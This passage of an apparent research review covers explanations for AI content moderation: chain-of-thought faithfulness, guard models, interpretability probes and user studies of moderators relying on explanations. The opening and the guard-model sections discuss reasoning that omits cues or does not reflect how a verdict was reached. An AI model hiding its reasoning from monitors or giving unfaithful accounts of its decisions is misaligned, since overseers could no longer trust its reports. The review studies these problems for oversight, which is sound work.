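*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) is more encouraging. It tests eleven models with cues that require some reasoning to use, such as an arithmetic problem or a logic puzzle whose solution reveals the answer. When a cue is too hard for a model to work out silently, the model has to write down the steps, where people can read them. The models also tended to write out their reasoning about cues they could have used silently, as long as they had not been told to conceal anything. Most misleading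 cues in moderation, such as a slur or a strike count, are simple enough to use silently, so a reviewer would have to rely on the model to mention them anyway. In the other experiments, how often this happens varies a good deal from model to model.

### Models that apply a written policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard writes a chain of thought before it rules on a post. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) says developers can review this chain of thought to understand how the model reaches its decisions. But the technical report released the same day, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025), warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was asked to interpret.

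This follows partly from how OpenAI trains such models. It developed the approach with an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it rewarded for matching human experts' rulings. It put no direct training pressure on gpt-oss-safeguard's chain of thought. This restraint is sensible because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks right may learn to produce it regardless of what led to the ruling. But it also means that nobody has trained the model to describe the policy accurately. A reviewer can use the reasoning to find the relevant part of the policy, but should read the policy itself before relying on the reasoning.

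A model that gives reasons may also be somewhat less accurate. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. In OpenAI's hardest test, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard was right on 46.3% of items, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. These scores look worse than they are because an item counted as right only if the model judged it correctly under every one of several policies.

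It is less clear whether the written reasoning improves the verdicts. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) examines guard models, which check what people type into a chatbot and what it replies. A network trained to give its verdict directly was as accurate as the same network trained to reason first. When the researchers had a reasoning model write its chain of thought again, the verdict almost never changed. The paper concludes that the verdict is fixed before the model writes its reasoning.

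Accuracy was the same without reasoning, so the reasoning probably added little on these tests. A stable verdict alone would not prove this, because two people who work through a sum correctly also get the same answer. The paper acknowledges that the tests may be too easy for reasoning to help. "Immigrants are parasites" is probably easy in this way, but reasoning may help with a post that quotes the insult to mock it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) mentions similar findings outside moderation, where models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

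Some designers now separate a model's reasoning from its text. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard model that reasons in lists of numbers and converts them into words only on request. To check the words, one person compared 100 examples with the written reasoning of the "teacher" model that the guard had learned from. Most of the examples kept the meaning of the teacher's reasoning, and they generally agreed with the guard's ruling. Because the comparison was with another model's text, it doesn't establish that the words describe what the guard computed, although a platform's reviewers would probably read them that way.

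### Checking the reasons against the policy

A platform can check some things about an LLM's reasons without knowing whether they are faithful. *ConsisGuard* (2026) argues that the reasons should apply the policy correctly and that the ruling should follow from them. An LLM misapplies the policy if it removes "artists are parasites" on the grounds that artists are a protected group. If it says that a writer rejects an insult but still rules the post a violation, its ruling does not follow from its reasons. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) turns similar checks into scores for hate-speech explanations and adds a score for whether the words an explanation quotes helped cause the ruling.

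LLMs do not reliably stay consistent with the reasons they give for a moderation decision. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) asks four models for several reasons for each decision and then questions them about those reasons. If a post is toxic because it both dehumanises and threatens people, either reason should be enough by itself. If a post is acceptable, all the reasons for accepting it must hold. The models' explanations seemed plausible, but the models generally did poorly when questioned about them. A moderator who finds that one of an LLM's two reasons for removing a post is wrong therefore cannot assume that the LLM would still remove it for the other.

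Mistaken rulings can also affect how the LLM describes the post. *Explain the Flag* (2026) reports that explanations of misclassified texts tended to include extra, sometimes irrelevant, details to justify the ruling, and that explanations occasionally exaggerated how toxic a text was. The explanations could still be fluent. Kath and colleagues describe research in which LLMs instead cleaned up the toxic wording and left out the words that broke the rule. The post is therefore a better guide to what its author wrote than the LLM's account of it, even when moderators find that account persuasive.

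Agreement between models is also weak evidence that their explanations report what they did. Majumdar and colleagues asked two LLMs to cite the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported their rulings on posts the platform had moderated. Each model left about half of the 177 rules uncited. How often the two models cited each rule was more similar when they gave the same ruling (a rank correlation of 0.82) than when they disagreed (0.58). For a post containing a crude insult about Christ, one model cited hostility to Christians and ruled the post intolerant, while the other focused on the language and ruled it rude.

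This can show a policy team which of its rules people might read in two ways. But a model that picked a ruling first and then looked for a rule to fit would produce the same pattern, so the pattern is not evidence of faithfulness. The human judges could not settle the question either, because two members of the research team often disagreed about which model had the better ruling or the better support for it.

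The length of a model's reasoning can track how difficult a decision is, even if the reasoning is unfaithful. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) showed pairs of invented posts to 1,854 people and six reasoning models and asked which post was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, which made the choice harder, people took 31% longer and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more reasoning. Davidson could not test directly whether this reasoning was faithful. The correlation between its length and people's response times was weak for single decisions, at 0.15 to 0.19, but reached 0.85 to 0.93 for averages over types of offensive language. A platform could therefore use reasoning length to identify which kinds of posts need human reviewers, but it would be a poor way to pick out individual posts.

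### Looking inside the network

Engineers who have a model's weights can also study the numbers it computes between input and output. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on those numbers. Engineers might take 2,000 posts, half of which quote an insult to reject it, run them through the network, and record the numbers at one layer. They would then train a weighted sum of those numbers to tell the two halves apart. If the probe works on new posts, the layer contains information about quotation.

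But the network may not use the information that the probe has found. A layer can contain information, such as a post's length or language, that has no effect on the post's hate score. To test whether the network uses the information, the engineers can change the layer's numbers in the direction that the probe has found and see whether the score changes. If the layer contains the information that the writer is rejecting the insult but the score doesn't depend on it, the engineers have found a fault that they may be able to fix.

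Concept-based tests estimate whether a classifier's scores depend on a concept, such as a neutral mention of immigrants. An analyst collects posts that contain the concept, along with a random set of posts, and finds the direction in the network's internal values that separates the two sets. The analyst then calculates whether moving other posts in that direction would raise their hate scores. If it would for nearly all of them, the classifier probably treats a mention of immigrants as evidence of hate. Unlike a word-importance score, the result covers many posts, and the concept can be something with no fixed wording, such as sarcasm.

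In 2022, Isar Nejadgholi and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council used a concept-based test on a classifier that sorted posts into several kinds of toxic language. For some kinds, the classifier had learned to use negative sentiment, as one would hope, but words for identity groups had more influence. This is the same fault as in the invented classifier that reacts to "immigrants", and the researchers found it because they had thought to test for it.

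Sparse autoencoders are meant to find patterns that nobody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the numbers in a layer of the first as a combination of a few patterns from a list of many thousands. Researchers then read the texts that activate a pattern most strongly and give the pattern a name, such as "insults that compare people to animals". A pattern that responds to posts from one forum might reveal that a classifier has learned to recognise the forum instead of hate speech. But the names are guesses, and the rewritten numbers never match the originals exactly, so a pattern that seems clear may leave out part of what the network does.

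Sparse autoencoders have not always been worth the extra effort. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers tested whether they could help detect harmful intent in chatbot requests. Simple probes on the model's original activations did better, including on kinds of requests missing from the training examples, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. A platform that already knows what it wants to detect should therefore probably start with a probe. The result is less relevant to searching for unknown faults, because a probe can't help until somebody suspects a particular fault.

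Examining a model's internal workings can also reveal what its written explanation omits. Zaman and Srivastava used a technique called the logit lens, which converts a network's intermediate numbers into the words they make most likely. They found concepts related to the planted cue inside the models even when the chains of thought did not mention it. In a moderation LLM, the same technique might show that user reports had influenced a ruling even though its stated reasons cover only the post. A specialist would have to run the test and interpret the result, and finding a concept inside a network does not establish how much it affected the answer.

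The review screens described in the public documentation for Coop and Ozone include no tools of this kind. Engineers at large platforms may use such tools without saying so publicly. A moderator could do little with a list of internal patterns, but an engineer could turn a finding into a short note for moderators, such as "this classifier often wrongly flags posts that mention immigrants". Moderators could act on that note without seeing any explanation of a post's score.

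## Experiments on explanations in content moderation

An explanation can describe perfectly how the network reached its decision and still be useless to the person reading it, so researchers have to test explanations on people and count their mistakes. Six studies published between 2023 and 2026 did this with hate speech and other illegal posts. Some found that explanations saved time or made people more accurate, while others found that they drew people towards wrong answers. The results depended largely on who read the explanations and how often the explanations were right.

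### Faster rulings at Snapchat

Only one of the six studies clearly tested a platform's own moderators. Calabrese and colleagues gave 25 Snapchat moderators 2,400 posts each, 800 in each of three settings. Moderators saw the post alone, with a generic explanation (the wording of the rule it supposedly broke), or with a structured explanation, in which coloured tags marked the target, the protected characteristic and the abusive words. No moderator saw the same post twice. The researchers varied the order of the settings and rotated the posts between them so that a batch of easy posts could not make one setting look faster.

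Generic explanations changed the average time by 0.02 seconds, which is indistinguishable from zero. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual 18.14 seconds. At that rate, a moderator would review about 214 posts an hour instead of 198. Nine of the 25 moderators were clearly faster with the tags, three were slower, and the rest showed no clear change. The three who slowed down had all started the experiment with the tags, when the posts were still new to them. Nearly half the moderators said the posts were unlike the ones they usually review.

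A survey afterwards suggests why only the tags helped. People who apply a rule all day gain little from seeing its wording again, and only 8% of the moderators said they consistently used the generic explanations. 60% said they consistently used the tags, and 84% preferred the tags to the generic explanations.

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy. But Calabrese and colleagues used tags based on people's annotations, because the best published model for producing such tags was not good enough. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missing and wrong tags, was only 53%. The researchers planted errors in a fifth of the explanations, so most were correct. Half of the errors made a harmless post look like a violation. The other half gave a wrong reason for a real violation, for example by tagging the wrong group as the target.

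One harmless post read "Women like me are scum? Shut up". The correct tags marked "Shut up" as a rejection of the insult, but the deliberately incorrect version left that tag out. "It's nonsense to say that immigrants are parasites" could be misjudged in the same way, because it also repeats an insult in order to reject it.

The misleading tags did not significantly change the moderators' accuracy on harmless posts. This is probably the best evidence so far that professionals can use explanations without being misled by the wrong ones. However, each moderator judged only 80 harmless posts in each setting, so the study could have missed a small effect. The answer key also came mainly from crowdsourced labels, so a moderator who disagreed with it may sometimes have been right. The explanations were wrong a fifth of the time, which gave moderators a good reason to keep reading the posts. Some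 noticed the bad tags and complained about them, and they stressed that they still had to read the whole post for context.

### Persuasive reasons for either answer

Tags mostly point at words in the post, but an LLM can write a whole argument for either side. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, tested how such arguments affect readers. They selected 100 tweets from the HateXplain collection, including 50 on which the original annotators had disagreed. They told GPT-3, an LLM from OpenAI, to explain why each tweet was hateful and, separately, why it was not, so one of the two explanations always argued for the wrong answer.

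The researchers recruited 2,400 American crowdworkers, who rated how hateful each tweet was on a scale from 1 to 5. Some saw no explanation, some saw one, and some saw both. GPT-3 wrote one set of explanations as short answers and another set step by step. The table gives the average ratings, and an asterisk marks those that differ significantly from the rating without an explanation. The last column gives the difference between the two averages, a rough measure of how well people told the two kinds of tweet apart.

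| What people saw | Tweets labelled not hateful | Tweets labelled hateful | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No explanation | 3.16 | 3.96 | 0.80 |
| Short case for "hateful" | 3.64* | 3.94 | 0.30 |
| Short case for "not hateful" | 2.73* | 3.57* | 0.84 |
| Both short cases | 3.14 | 3.97 | 0.83 |
| Step-by-step case for "hateful" | 3.25 | 4.39* | 1.14 |
| Step-by-step case for "not hateful" | 2.69* | 3.81 | 1.12 |
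| Both step-by-step cases | 3.13 | 4.11 | 0.98 |

The short case for "hateful" is the closest to what a reviewer would see beside a flagged post. It made harmless tweets look worse and barely changed the ratings of hateful ones, so the gap between their ratings shrank from 0.80 to 0.30. People found this case only slightly less persuasive when it was wrong, scoring it 3.37 on a five-point scale for harmless tweets and 3.60 for hateful ones. For harmless tweets, they found it more persuasive than the correct explanation, which scored 3.03.

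The step-by-step versions did less damage. They may even have helped people tell the tweets apart, though Wang and colleagues did not test the differences in the last column.

In the study's best-known result, GPT-3's explanations led people to misjudge about 20% of the tweets. A tweet counted as misjudged if the majority of three raters who saw an explanation disagreed with the majority of three others who saw none. One tweet told somebody to ban the Nazis before worrying about the writer's own tweets. Three people who saw no explanation rated it 2, 2 and 4, so the majority considered it not hateful. Three others read GPT-3's claim that the tweet played down Nazi ideology and rated it 4, 1 and 4. Their majority considered it hateful, so the tweet counted as misjudged.

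Two groups of three raters would sometimes disagree even without explanations. Suppose each rater has an 80% chance (an invented figure) of giving a tweet its usual label. The majority of three gives the usual label 89.6% of the time, and two groups disagree on about 19% of tweets. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the round without explanations, so nobody knows how much of the 20% is ordinary disagreement. The shifts in the average ratings are better evidence that the explanations influenced people, because they are mostly in the direction the GPT-3 explanations supported.

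Wang and colleagues recommend showing both sides. Average ratings then stayed close to those given without an explanation, but the short two-sided version still changed many labels, since increases and decreases for individual tweets can cancel out in an average. The step-by-step version changed fewer labels, but it averaged 173 words. Reading that would take about 43 seconds at 240 words a minute, more than twice as long as Snapchat's moderators spent on a whole post. Of the 300 people who rated tweets with the step-by-step version, 69 did not scroll to the end. Excluding their ratings reduced misjudgements further, though people who scroll to the end may simply be more careful.

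### Arguments for and against several answers

A platform could go further and withhold the recommendation. The software would instead set out the arguments for and against each possible ruling and leave the choice to the moderator. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed this approach in 2023 and called it evaluative AI. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues compared it with a single recommendation in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026).

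Their participants were 450 people in Germany acting as users, not moderators. EU law requires platforms to let users report illegal content and explain why it is illegal, and the researchers copied Facebook's form for these reports. Each participant looked through 12 posts, two of which were illegal. One of these, which began "Foreigners are parasites ruining everything", falls under the German criminal provision on incitement to hatred. For each report, participants had to pick the right legal provision from a list, give reasons and say what the platform should do.

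A third of the participants had no help. Another third saw one provision highlighted, with a short rationale. The rest saw arguments for and against the candidate provisions, with none preselected. For the two groups with help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. The researchers planted three kinds of error. For the post about foreigners, the AI might favour a similar provision (public incitement to crime), a related but overly broad one (such as insult), or an irrelevant one (such as the privacy of images). In the version with arguments, the researchers gave the wrong provision the strongest support and often filled in the others with weak or placeholder text, so those participants also got bad advice, but less directly.

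| | One recommendation with a rationale | Arguments for and against several provisions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chose the right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Chose the right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-percentage-point gap when the AI was wrong is far too large to be due to chance. The 4.7-point difference when it was right could be due to chance, although the study also did not show that the two designs were equally accurate. The evidence that a single recommendation saves time is borderline, because one statistical test fell just inside the usual limit for significance and another fell just outside it.

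Accuracy fell most when the AI wrongly recommended a provision similar to the correct one, and least when it recommended an irrelevant one, which people were better at rejecting on their own. The arguments therefore helped most with errors that were hard to notice.

Sekwenz and colleagues do not give the unaided group's accuracy in their text or tables, so it is unclear whether the tilted arguments helped or hurt. If unaided people chose the right provision 80% of the time, the tilted arguments lowered accuracy slightly and a bad recommendation nearly halved it. If they managed only 60%, even the tilted arguments helped. The figure would also help to show why people did better with arguments than with a recommendation. The unaided group had the same list of provisions with no arguments and nothing highlighted. If its accuracy was also about 74%, removing the recommendation might be enough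 to produce the improvement.

Which design is better also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the experiment it was wrong half of the time, and overall accuracy was 66% with one recommendation and 78% with arguments. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, the two designs would be equally accurate at an AI error rate of about 14%, and the single recommendation would be more accurate below that rate. This estimate relies on the uncertain 4.7-point difference, so the exact figure means little.

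People with one recommendation corrected 46% of the wrong suggestions and departed from 13.3% of the right ones. By the earlier formula, they would make fewer errors than somebody who accepted every suggestion only if more than about 22% of the suggestions were wrong. With arguments, the threshold is about 20%. Legally trained professionals would probably do better.

Choosing a better provision did not make people's reasons better. Two raters scored the written reasons on four five-point scales, including the number of legal elements covered and the depth of reasoning. None of the differences between the three groups was significant. According to the paper's abstract, a single recommendation "can degrade" people's reasons compared with no help, but in the results, people with no help scored slightly lower than people with a single recommendation on all four scales. These differences were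 0.05 to 0.15 points and could easily be due to chance.

Sekwenz and colleagues also expected the arguments to reduce over-removal when the AI suggested an overly broad provision. Instead, 91.7% of the 48 people with arguments chose a severe measure, such as removing the post or suspending the account, compared with 81.5% of the 54 people with one recommendation. The groups were small, and the difference was not significant. The result is also hard to interpret because all of these posts were illegal, so removing them may have been the right response. Without legal posts, the study's accuracy figures measure only whether people can find the right law for an illegal post, not whether they would leave a legal one up.

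### Better rulings that take longer

Explanations can make people more accurate if most of the explanations are right. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) asked 454 American crowdworkers to moderate 30 posts. Twenty were hard cases that a toxicity classifier had got wrong. Half contained subtle prejudice, such as a remark that a girl should get one of the boys to carry something heavy. The others were harmless but looked offensive, such as a swear-filled complaint about autumn rain. The explanations spelled out the stereotype behind a post or said that there wasn't one.

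Explanations written by experts raised people's accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly prejudiced posts and by 7.7 on the harmless ones. Explanations from GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3, raised it by only 2.4 points on the subtly prejudiced posts, probably because only 60% of them were correct. When GPT-3.5 wrongly explained one of these posts as harmless, 39.8% of people judged it correctly, compared with 55.4% without an explanation. On another post, a stereotype about transgender people, GPT-3.5's explanation raised the share of correct judgments by about 20 points.

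People did not always follow the explanations, and misjudged about a third of the subtly prejudiced posts even when experts had written the explanations and every one was right. Across all 30 posts, GPT-3.5's explanations supported the right ruling 83.3% of the time, but people who read them chose it only 77.4% of the time. On this small and unusual set of posts, GPT-3.5's rulings alone would have been more accurate than the rulings people made with its help.

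A study of intent labels found the opposite. Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Hate Explained*, recruited 100 people through the crowdwork site Clickworker and had each judge about 63 posts. A model tagged phrases with the writer's apparent intent, such as a threat or an insult. People were right 79% of the time with these tags, compared with 67% without them and 70% for the hate-speech classifier on its own. The paper reports the lead over the classifier as 12.9%, which is a relative figure equivalent to nine percentage points.

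Carvallo and colleagues also gave some participants randomly placed intent tags, a control that the other studies lack. Accuracy with these was 66%, about the same as with no tags, so the benefit of the real tags came from what they marked and not from the colouring itself. People rated the random tags as much less helpful and took longer over the posts, which suggests that they noticed something was wrong. They were worse at judging numbers, as participants shown the classifier's probability that a post was hateful and those shown a random one gave nearly identical ratings of how certain the model was.

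People may therefore cope well with nonsense and still follow a mistake that looks sensible. Carvallo and colleagues cannot settle this because they do not report results separately for posts that the real model tagged wrongly. Five senior moderators also picked the posts, and at least four had to agree on each, which would have removed many of the ambiguous posts that cause trouble in practice.

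An experiment on anti-Asian hate speech focused mainly on wrong flags. In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed 283 Americans 12 tweets from the pandemic that a classifier had flagged, half of them wrongly. Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw either words highlighted by LIME, which fits a simple model around one post, or a counterfactual, a slightly edited tweet that the classifier would not flag. The researchers wrote the edits themselves because the automatic ones were poor, then checked them with the classifier.

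Accuracy was below 50% in both groups with explanations. Someone who accepted every flag would have scored 50%, so the explanations did not make people good at finding wrong flags. The paper reports that highlights led to significantly higher accuracy than counterfactuals, but this is doubtful because the averages it gives, 47.6% and 46.5%, are much too close for the effect size it reports.

One of the counterfactuals removed the hashtag "#ChineseVirus" from a tweet that insulted Chinese people. The insult remained, but the classifier no longer flagged the tweet. An engineer can learn from this that the classifier relied too much on a hashtag, but it doesn't help a moderator decide whether the tweet is hateful, and the moderator may even take it to mean that the edited insult is acceptable. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this is why people who saw counterfactuals afterwards agreed more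 with prejudiced statements about China and South Korea than people who saw no explanation.

Explanations also affected how people felt. Scores on a scale of negative emotions rose during the task by 3.4 points for participants without an explanation and by 1.7 for those with highlights, perhaps because highlights let them look at a few words instead of the whole tweet. With counterfactuals, scores rose by 4.1 points for Asian participants and 1.7 for others. The study made many comparisons and these differences were only just significant, so some may be due to chance. But moderators read this material all day, and a small reduction in distress might justify highlights even if they don't improve accuracy. However, if highlights reduce distress because people read less of the tweet, they also make it easier to miss a phrase such as "Shut up" that changes its meaning.

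### Why speed says little about catching errors

Snapchat's moderators saved time with tags, while the crowdworkers in two other studies took longer with explanations. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the median time rose from 10.6 seconds without an explanation to about 15 seconds with one. Just naming the group that a post targeted, in a word or two, added about four seconds, so the extra time was not mainly spent reading. Carvallo and colleagues' participants took 33 seconds with intent tags and 27 without. The professionals already knew their policy and could use the tags to find the relevant words. The crowdworkers more often had to think about a point in the explanation that they had not considered.

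A platform that measured only output might reject worthwhile explanations. At the speeds in Carvallo and colleagues' study, a person without tags would judge about 133 posts an hour, 89 correctly and 44 incorrectly. With intent tags, the same person would judge 108 posts an hour, 85 correctly and 23 incorrectly, which nearly halves the mistakes and hardly changes the number of correct rulings.

Measuring accuracy as well as speed does not fully solve the problem. About 90% of the posts in the Snapchat experiment broke the rules, so a moderator who pressed "violation" every time would have scored about 90%, close to the best score that any moderator achieved with only the post on screen. That moderator would also have been extremely fast, but would have removed every harmless post. Calabrese and colleagues checked accuracy on harmless posts separately to avoid missing this. A platform that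 evaluates a new explanation tool by average speed and overall accuracy could easily miss it, especially if only 2% of its flags are wrong and a reviewer who confirms everything scores 98%.

### How far the studies can be compared

The six experiments differ in almost every respect that might affect the result.

| Study | Who took part | Where the explanations came from | How often the AI or its explanation was wrong | Main measures |
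|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calabrese and colleagues | 25 Snapchat moderators | People's annotations, with planted errors | 20% of explanations, including 10% with a wrong flag | Time, accuracy |
| Wang and colleagues | 2,400 crowdworkers | GPT-3, told which side to argue | One of the two opposing explanations for every tweet | Hatefulness ratings, changed labels |
| Sekwenz and colleagues | 450 lay people | Prepared AI advice, with planted errors | One of each person's two illegal posts | Choice of legal provision, time, quality of reasons |
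| Zhang and colleagues | 454 crowdworkers | Experts or GPT-3.5 | Never for experts, 17% for GPT-3.5 | Accuracy, time |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 283 crowdworkers | LIME on a real classifier, or edits by the researchers | Half of the flags | Accuracy, time, distress, stereotypes |
| Carvallo and colleagues | 100 crowdworkers | A trained tagging model | Not reported for the tags | Accuracy, time, perceived usefulness |

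The Snapchat moderators resisted wrong tags, and Wang and colleagues' crowdworkers moved towards GPT-3's arguments. These results don't establish that explanations mislead amateurs but not professionals, because the two groups saw different kinds of explanation. A reader can check a tag against the post at a glance, whereas an argument may include claims about history or intent that the post neither confirms nor contradicts. An experiment would have to show the same arguments to both groups to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the type of explanation.

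The source of the explanations also matters. Planting errors makes the analysis much cleaner because researchers know exactly where the errors are. But a real model's mistakes tend to cluster in posts with sarcasm, quotation or slang. Snapchat's moderators named slang and missing cultural context among the main reasons they are unsure in their normal work, so a model and a moderator may fail on the same posts. If so, experiments with planted errors make explanations look safer than they would be in practice.

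GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are also several generations old. A current model would probably write fewer wrong explanations, which should raise average accuracy. But people might not catch more of the remaining mistakes, since those might come with better arguments than GPT-3 could write.

The AI's high error rate in these experiments is probably the biggest obstacle to applying the results. Participants who were shown an AI's ruling or recommendation often saw errors, in some experiments half of the time. This is a sensible way to collect enough data, because at an error rate of 2% a person would have to judge about 50 posts to see one mistake. But people who keep finding mistakes learn to look for them, so participants may have been more watchful than a moderator whose last 200 flags were all correct.

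### What none of the experiments has tested

None of these studies gave professional moderators explanations from a real model, with the model's own mistakes, in their normal queue. Nor did any follow moderators for long enough to see whether they check less as they get used to a tool. A platform could study both by adding posts with known correct decisions to the queue and recording how often reviewers reverse incorrect flags and how often they reverse correct ones, with and without explanations.

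The timing of the explanation is also untested, because in all six experiments, people who got an explanation saw it while they were deciding. A reviewer could instead rule on the post first, then see the explanation and have a chance to change the ruling. This would preserve fresh review and still let the reviewer notice a missed slur or an unfamiliar term. It would take longer, so a platform might reserve it for appeals.

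The experiments also provide little evidence on whether an explanation adds anything to the model's verdict alone. *ComplLLM* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment with a suitable design, in which people judge whether a chatbot's final reply in a conversation is toxic. One condition gives them no help, another shows them only the AI's label, and another gives them short notes on features of the reply, such as "promotes violence", each with an excerpt and a sentence of explanation. The task is not quite content moderation, but a platform could run the same comparison on flagged posts.

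Showing moderators arguments for and against several rulings looks promising, but the people who used such arguments in Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment took nearly four minutes per post. Nobody has tried a version short enough for a moderator with 18 seconds. It might give one line for each side, such as "compares immigrants to parasites" and "quotes the insult to reject it". Longer arguments might suit the few cases that go to specialists.

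The experiments did not test faithfulness either. Researchers compared right explanations with wrong ones, but not faithful explanations with unfaithful ones that led to the same ruling. In Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-3 made no ruling for its explanations to be faithful to, because the researchers had told it what to argue. An experiment could test whether faithful explanations make reviewers better at predicting which other posts the model will get wrong.

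The largest gap is that none of these experiments tested decisions about accounts, like the account that posted only pictures of dogs. They all used text that people could read and judge for themselves. An experiment could give reviewers a mix of accounts from real fraudsters and wrongly banned users, and vary whether reviewers see all the login and device signals, a short list of the ones that mattered most, or only the model's score.

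## Experiments on people checking automated advice in other fields

Researchers in other fields have run hundreds of experiments in which people get advice from an AI and then make the final decision, for example about fake hotel reviews, loan applications or apartment prices. Few of the participants judged posts, but like moderators, they had to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

### Averages over many experiments

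A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Since the experiments measure performance in different ways, analysts usually convert each result to an effect size, which is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 10 percentage points, an effect size of 0.5 means a gain of 5 points.

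*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. It compared people who had AI help with people working alone, and with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) made the same comparisons for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers.

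To isolate the effect of explanations, other researchers have compared people who saw only AI advice with people who also saw an explanation. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found nine suitable articles. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found 27. An asterisk in the table marks statistically significant effects.

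| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Person with AI help, compared with person alone | Advice with explanation, compared with advice only | Person with AI help, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 articles | 0.59* | 0.07 | |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 106 experiments | 0.64* | | −0.23* |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 articles | 0.52* | 0.09* | |
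| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 420 papers | 0.53* | | −0.35* |

AI help makes people more accurate, but adding an explanation to the advice makes little difference. The explanation has an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, which is less than one percentage point if the standard deviation is 10 points. Even that may be too high, because Haag found an effect of 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05 in those with the soundest methods, and the smaller effect could easily be due to chance. The effects of feature attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals did not differ significantly.

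In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from AI help in experiments where the AI explained its answers. But those experiments may also have differed in their tasks or participants, and the 2024 analysis found no such pattern.

The negative numbers in the last column mean that a person and an AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, however, the combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI (an effect of 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study that used the same set-up for several tasks. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people with the AI's help with 69%. For photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and people with its help 90%. Vaccaro and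 colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. If so, a platform would gain most from its reviewers on posts that they can judge more accurately than the classifier, such as those in local slang, whether or not the reviewers are given explanations.

### Explanations that make people agree

An average effect near zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help about as much as they harm. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points to the second possibility. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowdworkers for three tasks: deciding whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). They chose the items so that the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the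 logic questions, which left room for each to correct the other.

Some participants worked alone, others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually words highlighted by LIME, and for logic questions it was a short argument written by an expert.

On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the software also highlighted the words behind the answer. The one-point difference between the last two could easily be chance. Highlights made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out. Explanations on the logic questions also helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Both highlights and explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, but no better at telling its right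 answers from its wrong ones.

The exception was the book reviews, where explanations raised accuracy by about 5% on the reviews that the AI got wrong. People working alone found most of these reviews easy, so people using the AI could see its mistakes and may have learned to rely on it less.

Bansal and colleagues also tried a version that highlighted evidence for both answers when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their overall accuracy did not improve. One difficulty is that the AI was right on 18 of the 25 reviews in its less confident half. A moderator who distrusted every flag the AI was unsure of would likewise reverse many correct ones.

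The task closest to moderation comes from education. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people whether short messages of praise to a student followed a written guideline, which favours praise for specific effort over a bare "good job". OpenAI's GPT-4 gave them advice that was right 80% of the time. The table shows how often people answered wrongly when GPT-4 was wrong, and how long they took per message.

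| What people saw | Tutors' errors | Other people's errors | Tutors' time | Other people's time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Message only | 51.6% | 53.6% | 6.7 s | 7.2 s |
| GPT-4's ruling | 66.0% | 75.5% | 5.9 s | 6.9 s |
| Ruling and highlights | 65.4% | 79.2% | 11.1 s | 12.6 s |
| Ruling and written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% | 10.3 s | 11.9 s |
| Ruling, highlights and reasons | 71.8% | 83.9% | 11.9 s | 12.1 s |

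Without help, people misjudged about half of the messages that GPT-4 got wrong, so people and GPT-4 tended to find the same messages hard. Seeing GPT-4's ruling alone caused much of the overreliance. Adding written reasons increased it further, while highlights had no significant effect. Neither reasons nor highlights significantly improved overall accuracy, and both added several seconds per message.

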